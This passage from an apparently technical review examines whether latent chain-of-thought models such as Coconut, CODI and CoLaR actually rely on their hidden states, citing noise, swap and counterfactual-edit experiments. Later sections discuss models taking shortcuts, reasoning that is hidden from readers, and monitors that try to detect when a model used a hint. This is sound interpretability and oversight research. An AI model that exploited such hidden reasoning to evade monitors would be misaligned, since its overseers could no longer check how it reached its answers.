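Cui and colleagues asked whether supervising the latent states more closely makes models depend on them more. They compared two methods they class as weakly supervised, Coconut and CODI, with two they class as strongly supervised, CoLaR and SIM-CoT (which they added to CODI).

They first varied the number of latent states at test time. Accuracy on arithmetic generally rose with more states. With no latent states, the Llama-based CODI model still solved around 30% of the problems, a little over half of its usual 55.6% and about the same as a Llama model trained to answer in a single pass. CODI therefore seems to have learned to answer directly as well as to reason in latent states.

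On ProsQA, the number of states made almost no difference to Coconut, CODI or even SIM-CoT, which has step-level targets. The exception was CoLaR, whose accuracy without latent states fell almost to zero on arithmetic and to about 50%, the level of guessing, on ProsQA.

In a second test, Cui and colleagues let the models finish their latent reasoning and then added random noise just before the answer.

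| Base model | Method | Arithmetic, clean | Arithmetic, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| | CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| | SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| | CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| | Written steps | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 34.1% | 3.8% | 97.8% | 89.0% |
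| | CODI | 43.6% | 8.9% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| | SIM-CoT | 42.2% | 7.1% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| | CoLaR | 18.4% | 2.8% | 77.5% | 46.8% |
| | Written steps | 43.6% | 0.1% | 81.0% | 0.0% |

(The paper's appendix gives 97.8% instead of 89.0% for GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA under noise. Neither figure suggests much reliance on the states.)

Cui and colleagues conclude that the latent models take shortcuts, because they keep some accuracy when noise destroys their hidden states, and that weak supervision makes the problem worse. CODI and SIM-CoT provide the most useful comparison because they differ mainly in the reconstruction loss. With Llama on arithmetic, the two have nearly the same accuracy without noise, but with noise CODI scores 27.5% and SIM-CoT scores 10.1%. With GPT-2, their scores with noise are much closer, at 8.9% and 7.1%, and Coconut scores lower than either. The evidence that stronger supervision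 reduces shortcuts on arithmetic therefore comes mainly from Llama.

### How much noise is too much?

Cui and colleagues drew every entry of the noise vector from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. In $d$ dimensions, the length of such a vector is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For GPT-2, this gives

$$\lVert\epsilon\rVert \approx 100 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 2{,}770$$

while the latent states have an average length of 24.4. The noise is about 113 times as long as the state. For Llama, with 2,048 dimensions, it is about 4,525 against 44.1, or 103 times as long. A typical entry of a GPT-2 latent state is a little under 1, and the intervention adds a number in the region of 100 to it. Cui and colleagues chose this size deliberately, to make sure that nothing of the state survived.

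Such noise can also break a model's ability to answer, as it did in the models that write out their reasoning. Cui and colleagues corrupted only the last token of these models' chains before the answer, leaving all the earlier equations in the input. In Carmen's problem, the model could have read 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40 and added them up, yet accuracy on arithmetic fell almost to zero. On ProsQA it fell to 0.4% and 0.0%, where picking either option at random would score about 50%. The models had evidently stopped producing either option, so the noise did more than remove one reasoning step.

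So the fall of written reasoning to zero can't serve as a benchmark for real reliance on intermediate steps. For the same reason, the drop in the latent models' arithmetic scores doesn't reliably measure how much reasoning their states carried. The ProsQA results are more reliable. Coconut keeps 99.4% under a disturbance a hundred times the size of its state, so it can hardly need that state.

The interpretation also depends on how many states received noise. Cui and colleagues describe adding it to the embedding of "the latent token", in the singular, after latent reasoning has ended. If this means only the last one, the answer could still draw on the five earlier states through attention, and some of the accuracy that looks like the result of a shortcut might come from latent reasoning. The runs with zero latent states don't have this problem, and for CODI they lead to nearly the same figure,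 around 30% compared with 27.5%.

Cui and colleagues also examined attention in one example from each dataset. When Coconut answers "gerpus" to a ProsQA problem, the tokens with the most attention all come from the question, except one that attracts attention regardless of content. When it answers 18 to an arithmetic problem, the tokens with the most attention are mostly latent states. This fits the other results, but "gerpus" is an invented word, split into three tokens, that the model has to copy from the question. It would attend to the question while spelling the word even if the latent states had determined the choice.

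### What CoLaR's collapse means

Cui and colleagues interpret CoLaR's near-zero accuracy without latent states as strong evidence that its answers depend on those states, but the unusual test setup may also contribute to the low accuracy. CoLaR normally determines when to stop reasoning, whereas Cui and colleagues fixed the number of states and inserted the marker that triggers the answer. With zero states, the marker directly follows the question, which wouldn't happen in training on worked solutions.

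An unfamiliar format can't fully explain CoLaR's near-zero score, since CODI also always trains with six states and still answers about 30% of arithmetic problems with none. However, CoLaR may tolerate the change less well. A Llama model of the same size can learn to solve about 30% of these problems in a single pass without intermediate states, so CoLaR either never learned to answer directly or can't do so in this format.

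ProsQA provides better evidence that the answer depends on the hidden states. CoLaR's accuracy there falls to chance rather than to zero, so the model probably still names one of the two options but no longer has the information to pick the right one. We would expect this if the answer depended on information in the states and the rest of the model was working normally.

CoLaR may need its latent states to produce an answer, but in these experiments, where each state compresses five tokens, they give it little or no advantage over a model that has none. With all its states, CoLaR scored 18.4% on arithmetic with GPT-2 and 25.2% with Llama. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's single-pass models, which have no latent states, scored 16.8% and 30.1%.

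### Training Coconut to use its states

How much the answer depends on the latent states can also change with the training schedule. Cui and colleagues noticed that a fully trained Coconut model answers immediately if it gets fewer latent states than usual. Given one latent state in place of the step about Carmen's crosswords, the model should still write out the sudoku step and the sum, as it learned to do in stage 1 of the curriculum. The later stages seem to have overwritten this skill.

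To address this, they keep mixing in examples from earlier stages. At stage $k$, the share of examples from stage $i$ is proportional to $i + 1$, so at stage 3 the shares from stages 0 to 3 are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This raised GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic from 34.1% to 41.1%, and from 24.9% to 33.5% when the solutions were in ordinary sentences.

They made another change for ProsQA. In the early stages, the loss covers only the next written step after the latent states, not the rest of the solution or the answer. This gives the model less practice at going straight from the question to the answer.

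| Coconut with GPT-2 on ProsQA | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Earlier stages mixed in | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Loss on the next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

Cui and colleagues take the 4.4% as a sign that the two changes together eliminate the shortcut. The model does depend on its latent states in a way that the original doesn't, and it loses only about four points of accuracy. But 4.4% is again far below chance, so the noise mostly prevents the model from naming either option. The result doesn't establish that the states contain the path through the graph.

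### Swapping states between problems

Swapping in hidden states from another problem can show whether the answer depends on their content or only on having something in the latent positions. The swapped states have a normal size and format but the wrong content. If the answer to Carmen's problem stays at 70 with states from a problem about apples, the model isn't using their content. If it changes to the number of apples, the content determines the answer.

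*CALR* (2026) applies this to two visual latent reasoners and finds a different failure in each. The model with continuous states depends on its latent positions (a dependence score of 0.42) but is insensitive to their problem-specific content. Deleting its states would make them look essential, but swapping them shows that they carry little problem-specific reasoning. The model with discrete codes hardly depends on them. Its accuracy stays near 0.53 when the codes come from another problem or are all the same, and falls only to 0.51 when they are deleted. Removing the question at the answering stage lowers its accuracy to 0.01.

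*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports tests on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on ProntoQA to do Coconut-style reasoning with five latent states. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and swapped either the latent states or the written reasoning between questions.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers that changed |
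|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Written | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| | Latent | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Written | 75.2% | 25.3% | 73.1% |
| | Latent | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Written | 75.2% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| | Latent | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | Written | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.9% |
| | Latent | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |

The latent states contributed little to accuracy. Up to 23% of answers changed, but about as many changes helped as hurt. This outcome was likely given the choice of tasks, because the models learned to use latent states on a logic task that doesn't require them and were then tested on questions that mostly measure knowledge. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that latent states matter for arithmetic, which these models were not tested on.

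The paper also tried to steer the models by changing their hidden states. For each layer, it trained a probe to separate two kinds of input, such as harmful and harmless requests, and then made the smallest change to a state that brought the probe's output below a threshold. On harmful requests, changing the latent states altered the model's behaviour as intended in 0% to 10% of cases. Changing the states behind written reasoning did so in 50% and 58% of cases for the two Llama models, but only about 12% for Qwen and Falcon. Qwen's success rates were nearly the same for written reasoning (11.9%) and latent reasoning (9.6%). The test measures steering of a model's compliance, not its reasoning, and a written chain usually has many more positions to change than the five in latent reasoning.

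*Do Latent Tokens Think?* also claims that Coconut encourages shortcuts. In one experiment, the correct option was C in about 75% of the training questions. After training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, up from roughly 30%. In another experiment, each training question came with a passage that hinted at the answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the hints pointed to the right answer, 13% without hints and almost zero when they pointed to a wrong one. These are serious failures, but any model might learn such patterns from biased data. The paper doesn't report results for a written-reasoning model given the same amount of biased training, so it can't show that latent reasoning caused the failures. It acknowledges that its explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts is largely speculative.

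### Which states matter most

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* looks inside the chain by setting one of the six latent states to zero and letting the model recompute everything after it. It tests Coconut and CODI with GPT-2, the 1-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The main measure is the share of answers that change:

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

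where $y_i$ is the normal answer to problem $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the answer with state $t$ erased.

On arithmetic, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers, depending on the state. On everyday-knowledge questions, the share was mostly below 10%. States in the middle of the chain often had the largest effect. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were generally less sensitive than smaller ones.

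According to the paper, the gap between the tasks suggests that arithmetic relies more on latent computation. The early-stopping results make this likely, but part of the gap may come from the answer format. A slight disturbance can change a numerical answer from 70 to 75, while a multiple-choice answer changes only if another option becomes the most likely. The measure also counts changes from wrong to right, so a model that is often unsure will look more dependent on its states than a confident one.

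These flip rates are modest compared with the effect of Cui and colleagues' noise, which made the GPT-2 version of Coconut lose nearly nine tenths of its correct arithmetic answers. The other five states may often be able to make up for a missing one, or the noise may have done much more damage than removing a step would.

To trace how one state affects later ones, the paper erases state $t$, stops the reasoning after state $s$ and measures how much the probabilities for the correct answer change. In models that write out their steps, at least 60% of this influence is between neighbouring steps. In the latent models, much more of it skips over intermediate states, and in Coconut it often goes directly from an early state to the last.

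This suggests that the states don't work like a chain in which 30 leads to 40 and then to 70. However, the model can attend to every earlier state when it answers. If erasing $c_1$ changes the answer after $c_6$, the information may have reached the answer directly from $c_1$ rather than through $c_6$. The comparison with written steps is also uneven, because the paper represents each written step by the hidden state at its last token, while a latent step is a single vector.

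### Whether later loops change the answer

For models that repeat their layers, the equivalent question is whether the later loops affect the answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues define a faithful process as one in which changing an intermediate state would change the answer. They consider it impossible to change these states in their looped model, Ouro, so they instead observe whether its answer changes from loop to loop.

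Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora and asked whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. The answers after the second and third loops agreed for 551 pairs, and those after the second and fourth agreed for only 361. By contrast, when a Qwen model wrote out its reasoning, a probe could predict its final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. The researchers conclude that Ouro updates its decision instead of justifying one it has already made.

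The changes show that the later loops have an effect, but they are a weak test of faithfulness. There are only two possible labels, so agreement on 36.1% of pairs means the model reversed its answer on nearly two thirds of them, more than the half expected from random answers. A general shift from mostly "yes" to mostly "no" could produce this pattern without any reasoning about individual pairs.

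*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) provides more convincing evidence that the loops are useful. In its tests, Ouro has to find, for example, the colour of a person's box, which requires linking the person to the box and the box to the colour. The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 58.3% of these two-step questions correctly after one loop, 76.3% after two and 93.8% after three. On questions about a single link, its accuracy was already above 95% after one loop, so the extra loops help when a question needs an extra step. Stopping early is also a fairer test for Ouro than for Coconut, because Ouro's training includes predictions after every loop. The fourth loop lowered two-step accuracy to 87.5%. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which didn't occur in the 2.6-billion-parameter model.

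### Do the states hold several solutions at once?

The early-stopping results count strongly against Hao and colleagues' explanation that Coconut solves ProsQA by parallel search, because the trained models give the same answers without any latent states to search in. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the model could still do some form of search while it processes the question, or when it is allowed to use its latent states. The results don't affect the proof by Zhu, Hao and colleagues that a transformer *can* search this way.

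Cui and colleagues tested arithmetic, where Coconut does use its states. They used the version of GPT-2 Coconut trained with mixed stages because it can continue a latent prefix in text. After a given number of latent steps, they sampled the rest of the solution as text 100 times and counted the different results. For comparison, they had a model with written reasoning generate the same number of steps deterministically, then sampled the rest.

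| Steps before sampling | Latent: next steps | Latent: final answers | Written: next steps | Written: final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 28.4 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The latent prefixes leave many more possibilities open. Cui and colleagues argue that a true breadth-first search would accumulate more possibilities with every step, but here the number soon falls. They infer that the model discards some along the way.

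The variety did little to improve accuracy. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. But the most common answer was correct about equally often, for 44.2% of problems after the latent step and 44.1% after the written step. After five steps, the most common answer was correct for 39.4% of problems with latent reasoning and 43.6% with written reasoning.

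The experiment shows that latent states leave the model less committed than written steps do, but it can't distinguish between search and uncertainty. A model may produce many different answers because its state holds several lines of reasoning. But a model with only a vague idea of Carmen's total will also produce 65, 70, 75 and 80 if it samples often enough, and some of those guesses will be right. The number of different answers can also fall even if the model is searching. An arithmetic problem has one answer, so the candidates should narrow as the calculation nears its end, and fewer sampled steps leave less room for variation.

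*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* includes a test with the same ambiguity. It uses yes-or-no questions to which the model gives both answers when sampled repeatedly, and scores each state by the smaller of the two probabilities, $\min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})$. The score is 0.5 if the answers are tied and close to 0 if one dominates. One answer dominates from the first state when the score uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer, but a probe on the same states finds support for both answers until the last state. The less likely answer can thus still be read from the states after the model mostly favors the other, but the test only includes questions to which the model gives both answers.

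Studies of the states' geometry have conflicting results on which method keeps more alternatives. The probe shows more competition between answers in CODI than in Coconut. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that Coconut keeps and expands all its reasoning paths while CODI's converge to two modes. That analysis describes how the states move but doesn't test whether changing them changes the answer.

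*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) proposes a control for such claims: a model trained with the same number of latent positions, format and curriculum as Coconut, but without feeding hidden states back into the next step. If this model's states show the same search-like patterns, the patterns aren't evidence that the latent loop performs a search. Another control keeps the loop but changes the order of the curriculum stages to test whether the patterns come from the schedule.

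### Does stronger supervision leave fewer alternatives?

Cui and colleagues infer from both sets of experiments that stronger supervision makes shortcuts less likely but also lets each state hold fewer alternatives, because it ties the state to one written solution. To compare the methods, they let each model complete its latent reasoning and then sampled 100 final answers.

| Method | Supervision | Different answers, GPT-2 | Different answers, Llama 1B | Correct answer among 100, GPT-2 | Correct answer among 100, Llama 1B |
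|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, mixed stages | Weak | 15.8 | 10.0 | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| CODI | Weak | 13.0 | 6.4 | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 13.6 | 7.5 | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| CoLaR | Strong | 3.2 | 7.6 | 23.3% | 33.2% |

The results don't support this idea well, though it is plausible. SIM-CoT is CODI with a reconstruction loss added, yet it produces a slightly larger number of distinct answers than CODI with both base models. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's stronger shortcuts reduce the variety of its answers. If so, weak supervision doesn't reliably preserve alternatives. CoLaR produces by far the fewest distinct answers with GPT-2, but more than either CODI or SIM-CoT with Llama.

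The first half of the trade-off therefore has some support, mainly from the Llama models on arithmetic, while the evidence for the second half comes largely from CoLaR with GPT-2. The four methods also differ in much more than the strength of their supervision. A cleaner experiment would vary the weight of the reconstruction loss within a single method, swap latent states between problems to measure how much the answer depends on them, and check whether the alternatives in a state are valid steps or wrong guesses.

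## Do the answers follow when the required reasoning changes?

As Coconut models train on logic puzzles, their accuracy on the original puzzles rises, but their answers largely stop following changes to the puzzle. Jin and colleagues found this by saving a model after every epoch and testing each copy on pairs of problems that differ in one sentence. Editing the question tests whether the model as a whole still works out what the facts imply, which replacing latent states does not.

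### One changed link

In a ProsQA-style problem, Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus. The question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. If the third statement becomes "Every brimpus is a scrompus" and everything else stays the same, the correct answer changes from lempus to scrompus.

A program makes these edits automatically:

1. It redirects the last link of the written path from the correct candidate to the wrong one.
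2. A breadth-first search, which visits everything reachable from the starting point, checks that the old answer is now out of reach and the new one isn't.
3. If the check fails, the program tries redirecting any other link whose removal would cut off the old answer.
4. If no single link works, it drops the problem.

This produced 405 pairs from the 500 test problems, 335 of them by changing the last link. Longer paths have fewer detours, so the program kept all 12 six-step problems but only two thirds of the three-step ones.

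The main measure is counterfactual responsiveness. If $x$ is the original problem with correct answer $A$, and $x'$ is the edited one with correct answer $B$, then

$$\text{responsiveness} = P(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A) = \frac{\text{share of pairs with both answers correct}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. A model that solves 80 of 100 originals, and the edited versions of 20 of those 80, has a joint correctness of 20% and a responsiveness of 25%. The division keeps a weak model from looking unresponsive just because it fails the originals. A model that picked one of the two candidates at random on every edited problem would score about 50%.

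### Accuracy rises while responsiveness falls

For Coconut with GPT-2, the counts for the 405 pairs develop like this:

| Epoch | Latent states | Originals correct | Both versions correct | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 218 (53.8%) | 172 | 78.9% |
| 11 | 2 | 295 (72.8%) | 205 | 69.5% |
| 15 | 2 | 322 (79.5%) | 220 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 339 (83.7%) | 128 | 37.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 367 (90.6%) | 104 | 28.3% |
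| 30 | 5 | 392 (96.8%) | 78 | 19.9% |
| 48 | 6 | 391 (96.5%) | 65 | 16.6% |

Between the start of stage 2 (epoch 11) and the end of stage 3 (epoch 20), accuracy rises from 72.8% to 90.6% and responsiveness falls from 69.5% to 28.3%. Joint correctness, the product of the two, falls from about 51% to 26%. The model therefore solves both problems in about half as many pairs as before, so dividing by a larger number of correct originals doesn't fully explain the decline in responsiveness. Most of the loss happens in a single epoch, when the third latent state replaces the third written step.

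The final model fails on 326 of the 391 edited problems whose originals it solved, and in each failure it repeats the original answer. This is much worse than guessing, so the model must be relying on something in the problem that the edit doesn't change. Jin and colleagues don't identify what that is.

They also compared the checkpoints that a developer would normally choose, the ones with the highest validation accuracy:

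| Model (GPT-2) | Responsiveness |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.725 |
| Coconut | 0.166 |
| CODI | 0.038 |
| Single pass | 0.003 |

Coconut solves 96.5% of the originals, compared with 75.6% for the model with written steps, but it gets both versions right for 16.0% of the pairs, compared with 54.8%. Choosing between the two by accuracy on the originals would favor Coconut, even though its answers mostly don't follow the edits.

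CODI scores low from the earliest checkpoints and never becomes responsive, with either GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama. However, CODI's published code doesn't cover ProsQA, so Jin and colleagues adapted it, and they didn't check their version on CODI's own benchmarks. Their settings also keep the last written step, which CODI drops for arithmetic. Dropping it might make the model more responsive.

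### Is it really the missing step?

The model might handle any altered problem badly. To test this, Jin and colleagues made a second kind of edit, which changes one statement but not the correct answer. They could do this for 345 of the 405 problems.

| Edit | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 79.4% | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Answer changes | 62.6% | 43.2% | 20.9% |

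Accuracy rises on the harmless edits, which rules out a general breakdown on edited graphs. But a model that ignored every edit would also do well on them, so this control doesn't show that the model takes edits into account. Apart from the order of the nodes, ProsQA's own generator could have produced the edited graphs, though they may be less typical than the originals.

Another possible cause is that Coconut's training code resets the optimizer at every epoch. Between epochs of the same stage, responsiveness barely changes on average (+0.004), but it falls at all six changes of stage, by 0.025 to 0.306. So resets alone can't explain the drop in responsiveness, though they may make it worse.

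Responsiveness also fell in two more GPT-2 runs with different random seeds, by 0.45 and 0.39 from epoch 15 to epoch 16, compared with 0.31 in the first run. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it fell by 42.3 percentage points between epochs 6 and 9, which cover stages 2 and 3 of a shorter schedule.

### What the latent states were doing

Jin and colleagues intervened on the latent states of the same checkpoints, mainly by replacing them with random noise of the same norm, a much milder disturbance than noise with a hundred times the norm. Replacing every latent state changed 13.9% of answers at epoch 6, 3.8% at epoch 20 and none at epoch 48, even though the number of replaced states rose from one to six.

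They conclude that the latent states lose influence over the same period in which the model loses responsiveness. But between epochs 15 and 16, responsiveness fell by 31 points while the influence of the states hardly changed. Noise in both latent states changed 5.4% of the answers to original problems and 10.6% of those to edited ones at epoch 15, and 4.8% and 9.8% at epoch 16.

A simpler explanation is that the latent states never contributed much to the reasoning on ProsQA. At epoch 15, the model still wrote out the third step and everything after it, so it could follow an edit by reading the changed statement as it wrote. When training removed the third written step, nothing took over its function. Consistent with this explanation, responsiveness in stage 3 falls most for three-step problems, which no longer have any written steps, and less for longer ones.

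One result from Jin and colleagues links the two declines more closely. They selected 68 pairs for which the model followed the edit at epoch 15 but returned to the old answer at epochs 16 and 48. On the edited versions of these problems, noise weakened the model's preference for its own answer less at epoch 16 than at epoch 15. This effect of noise fell by 1.12 natural-log units, but the 95% interval is wide (0.14 to 1.57), and the effect also fell in a group of pairs where the model followed the edit at both epochs 15 and 48.

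Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test by moving the latent states between the two versions of a problem. If the states carried the reasoning path, putting those from the edited version into the original should shift its answer from lempus towards scrompus. They tried this in both directions at three checkpoints, once with the first two states and once with all of them. Each variant changed only two of 2,430 answers.

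Part of this null result would be expected even from a faithful model. Most edits affect only the last link, so the first two states should usually be the same in both versions. But this doesn't explain why swapping all six states at epoch 48 also had almost no effect, since those states should include the changed step.

Swapping latent states between problems can have a large effect on the answer when the model needs those states. In modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the first latent vector of one problem with that of another. The two problems had the same last input but different intermediate values. The model's answer changed to the other problem's in 80.1% of cases. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also reports that replacing a problem's whole latent sequence with another's shifts the model towards the other problem's answer.

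### Opposite trends in arithmetic

ProsQA has two candidate answers per question, and this format might encourage shortcuts. Jin and colleagues therefore trained Coconut on two versions of the same arithmetic problems. In one, the model produces the number. In the other, it chooses between the correct number and a wrong one, which could be an intermediate result or a number close to the answer. For Carmen's puzzles, the options might be 70 and 40. They did not edit these problems because they had no program to verify the new answers, so the results only concern replaced states.

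| Share of answers that change | Epoch 4 | Epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, noise | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| Open-ended, states from another problem | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| Two options, noise | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Two options, states from another problem | 33.3% | 11.3% |

The model comes to depend more on its latent states when answers are open-ended and less when there are two options, much as it does on ProsQA. By the end, the latent states sometimes cause wrong answers in the two-option version. Replacing them with zeros there corrects 18.0% of the wrong answers but makes 8.1% of the correct ones wrong. Coconut is more accurate than written reasoning with two options (86.8% to 82.8% on the validation problems) but less accurate on open-ended questions (35.6% to 44.6%).

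A model that only has to reject an implausible number might reasonably skip the calculation, but the answer format may not be the only cause, because these models were trained separately from different starting points. The increase in the open-ended version could also come from the shift from written steps to latent vectors during training. At epoch 4 the model has two latent vectors and still writes out the later steps, which gives it a chance to recover from the noise. By epoch 25 it has six vectors and writes no steps.

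### Changing the training

Jin and colleagues then tried to change the outcome on ProsQA with GPT-2. They first kept the model in stage 2 for six more epochs, and responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69. In the first epoch of stage 3, it dropped from 0.65 to 0.44 overall and from 0.63 to 0.25 on three-step problems. The drop therefore comes from the change of stage, not from the amount of training.

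Two other changes aim to prevent the loss. One gives each new latent state a target. When step $j$ disappears from the text, the latent state in its place has to predict the first token of the concept that the step reaches, using the ordinary language-model head:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T| + m}\left[\sum_{t \in T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(c_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

$T$ is the set of remaining text tokens, $m$ is the number of replaced steps, $h_j$ is the latent state for step $j$, and $c_j$ is its target token. In Tom's problem, the targets are the first tokens of "terpus", "brimpus" and "lempus".

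The other change is to replay earlier stages. In about 30% of cases, the model trains on a version of the problem that still has at least one written step. Cui and colleagues used a similar mixture.

The table shows the runs that applied these changes from the first latent stage onwards. Each model had to answer with all six latent states, and then with only two so that it could write out the later steps.

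| Training | Accuracy, six states | Responsiveness, six states | Accuracy, two states | Responsiveness, two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 0.101 | 89.5% | 0.101 |
| Targets for latent states | 95.6% | 0.296 | 84.6% | 0.274 |
| Replay | 91.7% | 0.093 | 83.6% | 0.532 |
| Both | 95.8% | 0.282 | 88.0% | 0.555 |

When all the reasoning is latent, targets roughly triple responsiveness, from 0.10 to 0.30, and accuracy also rises. In runs that introduced the targets only at stage 3, responsiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.29. The targets don't prevent the initial drop at stage 3, but their advantage appears from stage 4 onwards.

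Replay doesn't raise responsiveness when reasoning is fully latent, but it raises it to more than 0.5 when the model can write some steps. This matches Cui and colleagues' finding that mixing in earlier stages wasn't enough by itself to make ProsQA answers depend on the latent states. It also supports the idea that the written steps are what lets the model follow an edit. Replay preserves the model's ability to write those steps, which doesn't help when all the reasoning is latent.

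### What the targets leave unexplained

These runs are the best evidence so far that step-level supervision can make a model's answers follow the facts more closely, as well as making its states easier to decode. But the improved model still fails on about 70% of the edited problems whose originals it solved. It gets both versions right for 28.3% of the pairs, compared with 54.8% for written steps, and its responsiveness of 0.30 is worse than choosing randomly between the candidates.

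The weak target may be part of the reason, because a first token doesn't always identify a concept. In a sample of 3,000 training questions, 17% of the targets shared their first token with another concept in the same question. Training a decoder to reproduce the whole step would be stricter, but nobody seems to have measured how models trained this way, as in SIM-CoT, respond to these edits.

It is also unclear why the targets help. Jin and colleagues report accuracy and responsiveness for the new runs but no interventions on the latent states, so the gain may not come through those states. Learning to predict the nodes on the path could improve how the model processes the question, and the answer could draw directly on that processing. The last step in a ProsQA solution reaches the correct answer, so the last target is the answer's first token, and some of the gain could come from this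 extra practice at answering. A run without the last target would test this, and a run that used random nodes at the right distance from the start as targets would show whether the gain requires the intended steps or just any valid ones.

Even a high score could come from a shortcut, because 335 of the 405 edits change the last link. A model could perhaps follow many of these edits by checking only the statements that mention the two candidates. The evidence also comes from only one task and two small models, with three seeds for the central result and one for everything else. The training changes were tried only with GPT-2, and the edits require a task with an automatic checker.

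### Edited images

The closest parallel comes from models that reason about images in latent states. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same but edited the picture by changing a colour, removing an object, or swapping shapes or positions. Each type of edit had 512 pairs, and the correct answer changed in 81% to 86% of them.

They compared three versions of a model. The first has no latent states. The second has eight, which are first trained to match features of the relevant image region. Reinforcement learning then rewards only the text of the answer. The third adds a loss during reinforcement learning that pulls the model's own latent states towards the relevant part of the image and away from parts of other images.

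| Version | Both answers correct | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| No latent states | 49–54% | 67–71% |
| Latent states, answer reward only | 5–7% | 6–9% |
| Latent states, supervised with image evidence | 68–73% | 82–86% |

(The ranges cover the four types of edit. The last column divides joint correctness by accuracy on the original images, as in Jin and colleagues' measure.)

When an edit left the correct answer the same, the supervised version changed its answer in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 11% to 13% for the version without latent states, so it isn't just more likely to change its answers after any edit.

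An important weakness of the test is that the model saw both images in one conversation, with its first answer still in view, so a low score may partly reflect a tendency to repeat earlier answers. The second version's accuracy fell from about 77% on the original images to about 10% on the edited ones, which looks like repetition. The set-up was the same for all three versions, so it can't explain the whole difference between them by itself, but training might have made one version more prone to repetition than another.

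Xiao and colleagues also ran the intervention that is missing from Jin and colleagues' supervised runs. They kept the image fixed and replaced all eight latent states with those from the edited image. This made the edited image's answer 46.8 percentage points more common in the supervised model and 5.8 points more common in the model with only an answer reward. States from an unrelated image had almost no effect on how often either model gave that answer. So in this case supervision made the answers both more responsive and more dependent on what the states contain. Without supervision, visual models seem to make little use of their states. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that even replacing the states with noise hardly affected the answers on three visual benchmarks.

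The results depended heavily on the form of supervision. When Xiao and colleagues only pulled all the states equally towards the relevant evidence, the model got both versions right for just 22.4% of the pairs, less than half the rate of the model without latent states. The rate rose to 59.2% when they also pushed the states away from the wrong evidence and concentrated the loss on states that receive more attention under the correct answer than under wrong ones. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks rose only from 61.5% to 63.6%.

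## Can hidden states be used to check, grade or correct a model's reasoning?

Researchers have tried to use hidden states to check how a model reached its answer, to reward good reasoning in training, and to fix mistakes before the model answers. The first two work to some extent, but mostly by predicting something about the answer, which is easier than establishing which steps the model took.

### Detecting that a model used a hint

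Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a monitor can detect that a model took its answer from a hint. In Carmen's problem, the hint would be "I think the answer is 70 but I'm curious to hear what you think." The model relied on the hint if it answers 65 without this sentence and 70 with it, but not if it answers 70 both times. The monitor receives only the run with the hint, so it has to infer what the model would have answered without it.

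The hints in the test give the correct answer, because reliance on a wrong hint would be too easy to detect. On arithmetic, CODI and SIM-CoT gave the same answer as a randomly chosen wrong hint less than 1% of the time when they hadn't seen the hint, so a monitor could detect reliance by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

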